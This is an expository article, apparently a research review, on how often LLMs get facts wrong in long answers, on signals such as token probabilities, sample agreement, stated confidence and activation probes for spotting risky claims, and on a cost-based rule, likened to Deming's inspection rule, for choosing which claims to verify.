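A biography mixes dates, places and relationships, so if models get some kinds of fact wrong more often, the risk varies within the answer. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, put short questions based on Wikidata, such as when Albert Einstein was born, to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These are the results for English:

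| Kind of fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% |
| Relations between people or organizations | 31.7% |
| Quantities | 16.5% |
| Places | 12.8% |

GPT-4o declined fewer than 3% of the questions. Typical errors included giving someone's date of death as their date of birth and confusing people or things with similar names. The sample had 500 questions of each kind spread over three groups of languages, so each English rate is probably based on fewer than 200 questions. That is enough to distinguish the rate for dates from the rate for places, but not from the rate for relations.

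The same gaps are less certain to appear in long answers. A model asked for a birth date has to give one or decline, but a model writing a biography can leave out a date it would probably get wrong. If models often do this, the dates they include would be more likely to be correct than Shen and colleagues' figures suggest.

The evidence from real biographies covers only an old model. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) traced each verdict in 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study to the words responsible. If a sentence gives the right birth date and the wrong birthplace, only the birthplace counts as an error. Numbers were wrong 36% of the time, proper nouns 31% and prepositions 12%. People's names were wrong only 13% of the time, probably because the prompt had already supplied the main one.

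A word's position in the sentence made an even bigger difference. Errors affected 9% of the first six words, 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. Every biography has beginnings and ends of sentences, so differences in difficulty between biographies can't alone explain this pattern.

These figures still overstate how much claims differ, because the risk of error varies more between words than between claims. In "Varnholt published *Snowmelt and Rivers* in 1972", the name at the start only identifies the subject, and the new information comes at the end. "Varnholt" could hardly be wrong, but a checker has to judge the whole claim, so skipping the name saves no work.

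Counts of errors by type can also mislead. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that 42.4% of 59 confirmed hallucinations were wrong numerical thresholds and only 10.2% were invented attributions. It does not give an error rate for each type of claim. Thresholds may well be risky, but if they also made up 42% of the claims in those answers, they would be no riskier than the average claim.

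### Do errors increase toward the end?

Longer answers contain a higher share of errors, at least from GPT-4o. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on biographies of 183 people, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automated checker compared each claim with Wikipedia, then searched Google for any it couldn't support. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 subjects other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

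The four-point drop understates the decline in the added text because it averages that text with the more accurate opening. If the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography, and claims are evenly spread, about 10.5% of the claims in the other 400 words are wrong, nearly twice the 5.5% in the short version.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. One is error propagation, in which an early mistake leads to later ones. They marked each claim as 0 if supported and 1 if not, and measured how strongly each mark correlated with those that followed. The correlation between neighboring claims was about 0.1, and at greater distances it was close to zero. This is too weak to explain the effect of length, but it isn't trivial for someone looking for errors. With an average error rate $\bar p$ and a correlation $r$ between neighbors, the chance that the claim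 after a wrong one is also wrong is

$$\bar p + r(1-\bar p)$$

At an error rate of 9.5%, a claim has about a 19% chance of being wrong if it follows an incorrect claim, compared with 9% if it follows a correct one. Neighboring claims often concern the same obscure episode, so this correlation doesn't show that one error causes the next.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers put errors into the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birthday from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence barely fell, from 92.0% to 91.5%, and across all later sentences it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. This is a fairly mild test, because little else in a biography depends on the exact birthday. A wrong profession might cause more errors in later sentences.

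GPT-4o's precision barely changed with the length of the text it had already written, which is evidence against another explanation, that models lose accuracy as the text they have to take into account grows. The model wrote a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. The precision of the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.5%, however long the first section was. The results were much the same when the first section covered the person's personal life instead.

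The remaining explanation is exhaustion, meaning that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less reliable ones. If so, 400 words on one topic should contain more errors than 200 words on each of two. The researchers compared the two arrangements using the same topics and total word counts, and the two-topic biographies were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. For early life and career, precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. This evidence is indirect and comes from one model, but it fits the other two results.

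The same experiment suggests that risk differs by topic within a biography. At 200 words per topic, early life and personal life together scored 85.4%, while early life and career together scored 88.3%. If the sections contain similar numbers of claims, claims about careers are roughly six percentage points more accurate than claims about personal lives.

The clearest result on position comes from the unaltered biographies in the error-propagation test, where 2.9% of claims in the first sentence were wrong, compared with 8.0% in the second and 9.2% in all sentences after the first. Most of the rise therefore comes right after the first sentence, which usually gives basic facts such as the person's profession and date of birth.

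Summaries of long documents show a more gradual decline. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divided each summary into five equal parts and used an NLI model to score how well the source document supported each part. For long summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the last fifth scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the first four, depending on document length. Scores also declined for Qwen and GPT-4o mini but stayed about level for Mistral-7B. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't simply a feature of summaries. These scores measure departures from the source document rather than false statements, which could follow a different pattern.

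Image captions seem to follow the same pattern. In captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model that describes pictures, *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) found an object that wasn't in the picture in 6.7% of first claims that mentioned objects and in 19.9% of those in fourth place or later. But only the longer captions have a fourth claim, and those captions may have more errors throughout, which could explain part of the rise. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing fifths of the same summary.

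By contrast, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, March 2026) found no systematic rise in errors toward the end of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about mostly obscure subjects. Its published curves cover answers with up to 12 claims, whereas the biographies in the length study had about 60 claims after the first sentence. Short answers may end before the model runs out of reliable facts. A small model may also have so few reliable facts about an obscure subject that its early claims are as error-prone as its later ones. Testing one model on both popular and obscure subjects, at several lengths, would show whether either explanation is right. For now, a rule to check the last claims first would help with only some models.

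### How concentrated are the errors?

The possible savings depend on how unevenly errors are spread. A useful measure would be the share of all wrong claims that fall in the riskiest fifth, but no study seems to have published one. Arithmetic sets an upper limit. If a share $\bar p$ of all claims is wrong, then

$$\text{share of errors in the riskiest fifth} \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{0.2}{\bar p}\right)$$

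About 10% of claims are wrong on LongFact, so one fifth of the claims could in principle contain every error. On FACTORY's hard prompts, 40% are wrong, so one fifth could contain at most half of the errors. Choosing which claims to verify can therefore help least on the prompts that produce the most errors.

The closest we have to a measurement of how errors concentrate comes from the legal systems. Das and colleagues counted the unsupported claims in each answer for eight systems and 317 questions. Of the answers with unsupported claims, about 61% had exactly one. One of the best systems, GPT-5 with keyword search, produced 51 unsupported claims on the GDPR questions, in 30 of its 149 answers. If the claims had been spread at random, about 43 answers would have contained at least one, so there is some clustering. Longer answers would contain more errors anyway, which may explain part of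 it. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) also reports that hallucinations cluster, in a much smaller test where 12 of 40 answers about a set of documents contained hallucinations.

Even a policy that knew in advance which answers were affected would spend most of its checks on supported claims if it checked those answers in full. The GPT-5 answers averaged about 18 claims, so the 30 affected ones contained about 540, of which about nine in ten were supported. Choosing claims within answers could save much more checking, but only if the bad claim looks riskier than the others before it is checked. The counts can't show that it does, because most affected answers would contain just one bad claim even if every claim had the same 2% risk.

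Shen and colleagues' error rates allow a rough estimate of how well a policy could find errors if it chose claims only by the kind of fact they state. Suppose an answer contains equal numbers of dates, relations, quantities and places, and each kind is wrong as often as in their test. The average risk of error is then 23.8%. Checking one fifth of the claims, all of them dates, would cover about 29% of the errors, compared with 20% for a random choice. Checking all the dates and relations, half of the claims, would cover 69%. To cover 80% of the errors by checking one fifth of the claims, a policy would have to choose claims that are wrong 95% of the time, four times the average. The kind of fact is nowhere near that informative, so such a policy would need better risk signals, perhaps from the model itself.

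## Can risky claims be recognised before they are checked?

The kind of fact alone is a weak guide to risk, so researchers have mostly looked for better signals from the model that wrote the answer. They use the probabilities it assigned to its words, its other answers to the same prompt, the confidence it states, and the numbers it computes internally while writing.

### Measuring a risk signal

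The usual measure of a signal is AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported claim has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{unsupported}} > r_{\text{supported}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(r_{\text{unsupported}} = r_{\text{supported}})$$

Suppose a signal gives the six claims about Ilse Varnholt these scores:

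| Claim | Risk score | Verdict after checking |
|---|---|---|
| The book came out in 1972 | 0.70 | Refuted |
| She joined the flood service in 1958 | 0.50 | Supported |
| She came from Aarhus | 0.40 | Not enough evidence |
| She led the office for eleven years | 0.30 | Supported |
| She wrote *Snowmelt and Rivers* | 0.15 | Supported |
| She was a hydrologist | 0.05 | Supported |

Pairing each of the two unsupported claims with each of the four supported ones gives eight pairs. The signal orders all but one correctly (Aarhus should rank above 1958), so its AUROC is 7/8, or about 0.88. Random scores would average 0.5.

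The next table shows the estimated share of errors that a policy would check if it covered the riskiest fifth of claims. AUROC doesn't give this share directly, so the estimates assume that the scores of supported and unsupported claims follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Errors reached if 10% of claims are wrong | If 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.67 | 38% | 33% |
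| 0.80 | 57% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 56% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 67% |

AUROC also ignores calibration. A signal that scored every unsupported claim 0.02 and every supported claim 0.01 would have a perfect AUROC, but nobody could read those scores as probabilities.

### Token probabilities

A model that is guessing often spreads its probability over several continuations. To score a claim, a program finds the tokens that express it in the answer and combines their probabilities. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

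$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

It equals 1 if the model was certain of every token and rises as the probabilities fall. Entropy takes into account all the tokens v that the model could have written at position i:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

Some methods use the highest entropy among the claim's tokens as its score.

Both measures also rise when the model is merely choosing between phrasings or topics. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, try to remove this effect with Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP). Suppose the answer says "She published *Snowmelt and Rivers* in 1972". After "in", the model gave 30% to "1972", 30% to other years and 40% to the names of cities. A city would have made a different claim, about where the book appeared,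 so CCP leaves it out. An NLI model sorts the alternatives by meaning, and the score for each word is

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{conflicting meaning})}$$

For "1972", this gives 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. "Published" would score close to 1 if its main alternative was "wrote". The product of the word scores is the confidence for the claim, and a low product means a high risk.

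Fadeeva and colleagues report that their method, CCP, improved strongly on other token-based scores for biographies by seven models in four languages. In a human evaluation, it was competitive with a checker that used external knowledge. Later tests by other groups are less encouraging. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) compared several signals on biographies and on LongFact, using five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On biographies, CCP had an average AUROC of 0.65, against 0.64 for maximum entropy and 0.62 for perplexity. On LongFact, all three were between 0.53 and 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

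Token probabilities do better when the target is a single name or date. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) scored names, dates, citations and similar details individually. Perplexity and entropy reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact. Scoring a whole claim may dilute the signal because many of its words carry no risk of error, but the two studies also used different models and labels, which could contribute to the difference.

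### Agreement between samples

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the model's output. It asks the model for several more answers to the same prompt and looks for each statement in them, on the assumption that a model repeats what it knows and varies what it invents. For a claim c and m further answers, the simplest score is the share of answers that imply the claim:

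$$A(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[r_j \Rightarrow c]$$

If all five new biographies call Varnholt a hydrologist but only two date the book to 1972, the first claim scores 1.0 and the second 0.4. An NLI model's probability can replace the yes-or-no judgment, so that a partial match receives partial credit.

The long-text version of semantic entropy scores each claim separately. A model turns the claim into a question ("When did *Snowmelt and Rivers* come out?"), answers it several times, and groups the answers by meaning. The score is −Σ qₖ log qₖ, where qₖ is the share of answers in group k. Two answers of 1972, two of 1976 and one of 1974 give a score of 1.05, and five identical answers give zero.

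Many claims, however, don't convert into good questions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and variation between them doesn't indicate an error. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" instead would reveal the expected answer.

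Graph-based scores use more of the information in the samples. In 2024, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, proposed the following steps:

1. Sample five or ten answers to the prompt.
2. Split several of them into claims and merge duplicates into one list.
3. Draw a link between an answer and a claim whenever the answer supports the claim.
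4. Score each claim by its closeness to everything else in this network.

Closeness is the number of other nodes (answers and claims) divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them. A claim is one step from an answer that contains it and two steps from any other claim in that answer. Suppose a network has five answers and eleven claims, and two of the claims each appear in two answers. One of these shares an answer with eight of the other ten claims, and the other with only four. If all remaining nodes are as near as possible, their closeness scores are 15/35 (0.43) and 15/43 (0.35). Both score 0.4 on simple agreement, because each appears in two of the five answers. Jiang and colleagues found that false claims tend to lie farther from other claims.

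On biographies by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, closeness reached AUROCs of 0.84–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for simple agreement. I suspect these scores are high partly because of which claims the test included. Jiang and colleagues scored all the distinct claims from five samples, and a claim that appears in only one of the five is easy to identify as risky. A policy for checking one answer ranks only the claims in that answer.

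The comparison by Bouchard and colleagues is closer to that task. They asked five models for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 other subjects (chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains), and sampled ten further answers to each prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Signal | Biographies | Science and geography |
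|---|---|---|
| Agreement with sampled answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Best graph-based score | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Best score from one question per claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Simple agreement never had an AUROC more than 0.01 below that of the best method. It worked best when an answer that didn't mention a claim counted against that claim. Counting only contradictions lowered the AUROC on biographies to 0.63–0.73, so omissions are informative too. Going from one sample to three raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01. Scoring whole sentences never gave an AUROC above 0.72, so the answer has to be split into claims first.

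The same study comes close to measuring how concentrated errors are. About 28% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were wrong. After the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half, about 10% of the remaining claims were wrong. The removed half therefore contained roughly 82% of the errors. The bell-curve assumption predicts about 80% for this signal, so the estimates in the earlier table are probably reasonable.

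These AUROCs seem to pool claims from hundreds of answers, though, so some of the ranking may only separate obscure subjects from famous ones. If popular and obscure rivers supplied equal numbers of claims, GPT-5's error rates on them (26% and 50%) would give a signal based on popularity alone an AUROC of 0.63, even though it couldn't rank two claims about the same river. The science and geography set contains only subjects with long Wikipedia articles, which may be one reason its AUROCs are lower. Computing AUROC separately for each answer and averaging the results would better test whether a signal can identify the riskier claims within an answer.

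### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, but the wording and timing of the question matter a lot. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, asking for a confidence score while splitting the answer into claims gave an AUROC of about 0.54 on biographies. Asking about each claim afterwards gave 0.68–0.75. A variant called P(True) asks repeatedly whether the claim is true and uses the share of "true" replies. It reached 0.76 with GPT-4 but only 0.58 with Llama-3. Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples usually worked better than agreement alone, probably because the confidence scores broke ties.

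Newer models may be better at recognising risky claims. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave models isolated claims from nine datasets, including claims written by people, without letting them search. Three small models averaged an AUROC of 0.72 when they stated a score, and the much larger GPT-4.1 reached 0.84. With five search snippets per claim, the small models reached 0.78, still below GPT-4.1 without search. Many of the claims were simple, such as which country a city is in. The small models also refused to judge up to 58% of the claims in some non-English tests.

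Training can improve a model's stated confidence. Liu and Wang (*Think Through Uncertainty*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to list its claims with a confidence for each. An external checker labeled the claims, another model corrected confidences that didn't match the labels, and the training rewarded the corrected version over the original. On FactBench, the stated confidences had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the untrained model's token probabilities. On biographies, the AUROC was slightly lower than before training (0.68 against 0.69).

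Liu and Wang also tried rewarding correct claims and accurate confidence at the same time, but this made the model overconfident. As it learned to write more correct claims, high confidence was more often accurate, and about 95% of its stated confidence scores ended up above 0.9. They therefore trained for correctness and confidence separately, and excluded the confidence scores from the rewards when training for correctness.

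### Probes inside the model

While a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these numbers whether the token belongs to an error. Obeso and colleagues used the simplest kind:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here **h**ᵢ contains the activations for token i at a layer near the end of the model, **w** and b are learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The score of a name or date is the highest score among its tokens, because an average would hide an error in only part of the phrase. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last digits may be wrong.

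To train the probe, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names, dates, citations and similar details in model answers. The main probes used about 25,000 labeled answers. A second version, called LoRA, also trains small additions to the model's weights, which improves detection but can change what the model writes. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, in that order. HealthBench is a set of medical questions that the researchers did not use in training.

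| Signal | LongFact | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.65, 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.85, 0.87 | 0.86, 0.87 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.91 |

At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct details, the LoRA probes caught about 70% of the wrong ones. In an answer with 100 details, ten of them wrong, the probe would flag about sixteen, seven of them wrong, and leave three errors among the other 84. That looks useful for choosing which details to check later. The probe works less well as a filter on its own. When Obeso and colleagues made a model refuse short questions whenever the probe's score was high, a meaningful drop in errors also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

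These are among the best results for any signal in long text, but they are hard to compare with the others. The probe scores details rather than claims, and many false claims contain no invented detail. If the biography credited Varnholt with someone else's book, the claim would be false even though the person and the title were both real. The labels are also noisy. In a test with planted errors, the labeling method found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues did not test simple agreement between samples, the strongest low-compute method in Bouchard and colleagues' comparison. I would want to see probes and sample agreement compared on the same claims before concluding that probes are much better.

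### Dates, numbers, rare names and length

A program can also look for features that it can detect without a model, such as a date, a number or a name with few Wikipedia page views. GPT-4o's error rates on short questions range from 34% for dates to 13% for places. If each kind of fact is equally common, these rates imply that the kind of fact alone predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.64. That is close to the AUROC of models' stated confidence in Bouchard and colleagues' test, and checking the kind of fact takes almost no computation. But the figure may not hold for long answers. Neither the comparison of sampling methods nor the probe study includes such a rule as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate signals improve on it.

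When Vazhentsev and colleagues grouped claims by the popularity of their subject, token probabilities failed to predict whether claims about the rarest subjects were correct, but improved with popularity. Stated confidence scores worked best on the rarest subjects. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a claim about an obscure person is correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) makes a more general case for simple baselines. It tests detectors on three sets of short questions, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Researchers had often graded such answers with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE penalizes long answers even when they are correct, so a detector that only responds to length can look good. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers instead, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on one set.

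Length remained informative even with the better grader, because wrong answers tended to be longer. These are average AUROCs for models that had seen five example answers:

| Signal | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Eigenscore (based on activations) | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

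Response length predicts errors about as well as several detectors do, and Eigenscore may largely be measuring length, since the two have correlations of 0.83 and 0.89. Semantic entropy outperformed length for both models. Some of length's predictive power could come from the test counting refusals as errors, because a refusal is usually longer than a two-word answer.

The finding matters less for choosing which claims to check within a long answer, since they all share that answer's length. But it suggests that anyone testing a new signal on long text should check that the signal doesn't just reflect the length of the claim or the popularity of the subject.

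### Access and cost

The AUROCs below come from different tests, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work | AUROC in long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity or entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.52–0.76 |
| CCP | Probabilities of alternative tokens | NLI comparisons | 0.51–0.68 |
| Agreement between samples | Output only | 5–10 more answers, then comparisons | 0.66–0.90 |
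| Closeness | Output only | About three times the model calls of agreement | 0.64–0.93 |
| Semantic entropy | Output only | About seven calls per claim in Bouchard and colleagues' setup | 0.54–0.72 |
| Stated confidence, untrained | Output only | A few tokens, or one call per claim | 0.50–0.75 |
| Probe | Activations and labeled training data | Almost none once trained | 0.85–0.91 (details only) |
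| Kind of fact | Text only | Almost none | About 0.64 (estimated from short questions) |

The choice of method often depends on how much access the checker has to the model. Fan, Duan and Xu could not compute the token-based scores for GPT-4o, and Bouchard and colleagues could not get token probabilities for Llama 4 from the service they used. A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't see its activations either. It could instead run the finished text through an open model with a probe, which takes one extra pass. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC on text by other models.

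Sampling can use more tokens than the check it is meant to avoid. The answers in FaStfact-Bench average 465 words, or roughly 620 tokens, so ten more samples would take about 6,200 tokens, which is more than FaStfact uses to check the whole answer but only about an eighth of what SAFE uses. Most providers also charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and the samples have to come from the model that wrote the answer, which may be an expensive one. Ten samples make sense before a check like SAFE's, but hardly before one that uses as few tokens as FaStfact's. Five samples use half as many tokens as ten and rank claims almost as well.

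Asking about each claim separately takes even more computation. For an answer with 25 claims, the question-based scores in Bouchard and colleagues' test would take about 176 model calls, while a checker that uses one query per claim would need 25 searches and 25 verdicts. An AUROC of about 0.6 does not justify that many calls.

### Errors that the model repeats

The most serious objection to these signals is that a model can be confidently wrong. If its training data contains a common mistake, the model may write the mistake with high probability, repeat it in every sample, and give it a high confidence rating. All the signals would then indicate that the claim needs no check.

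In the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies, about 10% of the claims in the more consistent half were still wrong, and these made up roughly 18% of all the errors. Some of them may be labeling mistakes, since GPT-4o gave a different verdict on about 8% of a sample of Gemini's claims. But a gate that skipped the more consistent half would miss every real error in it, however good the later check was.

Fan, Duan and Xu offer a partial reply, describing a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a career to match. Because each sentence follows from the mistake, agreement between the sampled biographies is misleadingly high. When the researchers asked about the profession alone, in a new session, the model gave inconsistent answers.

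Their method writes up to three questions about each claim, has the model answer them without the biography, and measures how far the answers contradict the biography up to that point. It also assigns a higher risk to claims that closely follow a contradicted one. Combining this with agreement between samples raised the average AUROC from 0.83 to 0.86 on biographies and from 0.72 to 0.74 on LongFact. These gains are small, and the method takes a lot of computation. GPT-4o wrote about 61,000 short answers for 9,000 claims. The method also can't detect a mistake if the model repeats it when answering without the biography.

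A signal from another model might catch some of those mistakes, if the two models don't share them. The probe study offers some support for this, since probes on larger models did better on text from every model tested. But models trained on much the same web pages will share many misconceptions, which only outside evidence can expose.

### Moving to new subjects and models

Bouchard and colleagues used claims by Llama 4 to test whether a threshold chosen on one kind of text suits another. They concluded that thresholds transfer between biographies and science with little loss. On biographies, a threshold tuned on other biographies gave an F1 score of 0.84 for identifying correct claims, and one tuned on science and geography gave 0.81.

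But this F1 score is a weak test, because a rule that accepted every claim would also score 0.81 on the biographies, where 69% of claims were correct. On science and geography, the borrowed threshold scored 0.83, while accepting every claim would score about 0.85. So the experiment doesn't show that a borrowed threshold helps find errors. The same signal from the same model also ranked claims less well on the new subjects, with AUROC falling from 0.79 to 0.67.

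Trained signals have a mixed record. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained several probes on short claims about entities and tested them on eight other datasets. Most did well on the original kind of claim but much worse on the other datasets. UHead, a detector trained in advance on long answers, scored highest on long text but averaged only 0.63 over all nine datasets. INTRA, the team's own method, combines probes from the middle layers of the model and did better, averaging 0.73 across three models. For Llama-3.1-8B, INTRA scored 0.78, the same as the model's own verdicts when given search snippets, and took about a twentieth of the computing time.

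The training data seems to explain much of the difference. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on long answers about many subjects, and performance did not drop on unseen medical questions. When they trained on short trivia answers instead, the AUROC on long text was about 0.10 lower. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants a probe for long text, because short answers are much easier to label.

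All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. In the probe study, errors were harder to detect in text by larger models, perhaps because a small detector lacks the facts that a larger model gets right. If that pattern continues, the AUROCs reported here may be too high for current models. A developer would have to remeasure the signal on a few hundred labeled claims from the current model, and again whenever the model changes.

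## When is a claim worth checking?

A risk signal ranks claims, but deciding which ones to check also requires a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake could do. A 1% risk may justify a one-second check if a mistake could injure someone, while a 10% risk may not justify thirty searches to confirm the year an old book was published.

### The break-even point

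A basic rule needs six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example from the Varnholt biography |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the claim is wrong | The book didn't come out in 1972 |
| d | Chance that the check catches a wrong claim | The search finds the catalogue entry for 1976 |
| f | Chance that the check rejects a right claim | She did come from Aarhus, but the search finds nothing about it |
| L | Loss from a wrong claim left in | A student cites the wrong year |
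| H | Harm from rejecting a right claim | The reader never learns her home town |
| c | Cost of the check | Searches and model calls |

L, H and c have to be in the same unit, such as cents. Without a check, the expected loss from a claim is pL. With one, the policy pays c, still loses L if the claim is wrong and the check misses it, and loses H if the claim is right and the check rejects it:

$$c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fH$$

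The check pays when this total is less than pL, which simplifies to

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)fH$$

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. The right side is its price plus the damage it does to right claims. Solving for p gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{c + fH}{dL + fH}$$

A claim is worth checking if its risk is above this threshold. If the threshold is above 1, no claim is worth checking. The derivation assumes that removing a wrong claim does no harm and that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each claim.

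Checking a claim can do more harm than good even when the check uses no resources (c = 0). If a claim is almost certainly right, a rejection is probably a mistake. The threshold for checking therefore stays above zero whenever the checker sometimes rejects right claims.

### Forty claims with four errors

Suppose an answer contains forty claims. Eight each have a 40% chance of being wrong, and the other thirty-two each have a 2.5% chance. On average, 3.2 of the eight and 0.8 of the thirty-two will be wrong. If a check catches 60% of wrong claims, checking only the eight catches 1.92 errors on average, and checking all forty catches 2.4. Checking only the eight therefore catches 80% as many errors with 20% of the checks.

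Whether the other 0.48 errors justify 32 more checks depends on the costs. If c = 1, f = 0.05, H = 5 and L = 20, the threshold is 1.25/12.25, or about 0.10, so only the eight risky claims are worth checking. If L is 200 instead, the threshold is about 0.01 and all forty claims are worth checking.

| Policy | Errors caught | Right claims rejected | Total cost, L = 20 | Total cost, L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
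| Check none | 0 | 0 | 80 | 800 |
| Check the riskiest eight | 1.92 | 0.24 | 51 | 425 |
| Check all forty | 2.40 | 1.80 | 81 | 369 |

With L at 20, making all 40 checks is slightly worse than making none. The first eight save about 29 units, but the other 32 lose about 30 because, on average, those 32 catch only half an error and reject one or two correct claims.

L is hard to estimate, but a rough figure is often enough, because checking only the eight is the cheapest of the three policies for any L between about 5 and 83.

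A checker that catches more errors doesn't necessarily lower the threshold. The labeling method in the probe study has a catch rate of 81% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. With those rates and L at 20, the threshold is 0.106, almost the same as before, because the additional false alarms offset the additional catches. Even if the check were free, the threshold would be 0.047, so running it on the 32 safe claims would do more harm than good.

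### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories face a similar decision about whether to inspect incoming parts. W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for this in *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with examples. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part. Inspecting no parts is cheapest if the share of bad parts is below k₁/k₂, and inspecting all of them is cheapest if the share is above it. With a perfect check (d = 1 and f = 0), the threshold for claims reduces to c/L, which has the same form.

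In one example, a television manufacturer tested every circuit for $0.30, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing would have broken even if 1% of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. The manufacturer therefore wasted nearly all of the $18 it spent testing a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could inspect a transaction for $0.25, and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Inspection would break even if one transaction in 2,000 was wrong. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store should inspect every transaction.

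Inspecting half the parts is never the cheapest policy under this rule. Every part carries the same risk, so if inspecting one saves money on average, inspecting the next does too. Imperfect inspection moves the threshold but doesn't change this argument.

Other assumptions of Deming's rule fit claims less well. The rule assumes that a bad part always makes the product fail a final test and that the factory has good parts to replace it with. A finished answer may not get a final test, so a wrong claim may reach the reader, and L has to include the harm it does there. Deleting a wrong year also leaves the answer without the right one.

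Papadakis, who analyzed the rule using manufacturing cases, stresses that it assumes a stable process. The factory has to monitor production with control charts, which show when variation is unusual, and keep batches from unstable periods away from the inspection point. A language model's answers resemble a mixture of batches, because claims about obscure subjects are riskier than claims about popular ones. A selective policy in effect sorts claims into groups of similar risk and applies Deming's rule to each group. In the forty-claim example with L at 20, the policy checks all of the risky group and none of the safe group.

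Even when the policy is to inspect none of the material, SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is still in control. A gate that decides which claims to check needs something similar, such as regular checks on a few of the claims it would normally skip, because a new model or a new kind of question could raise their risk.

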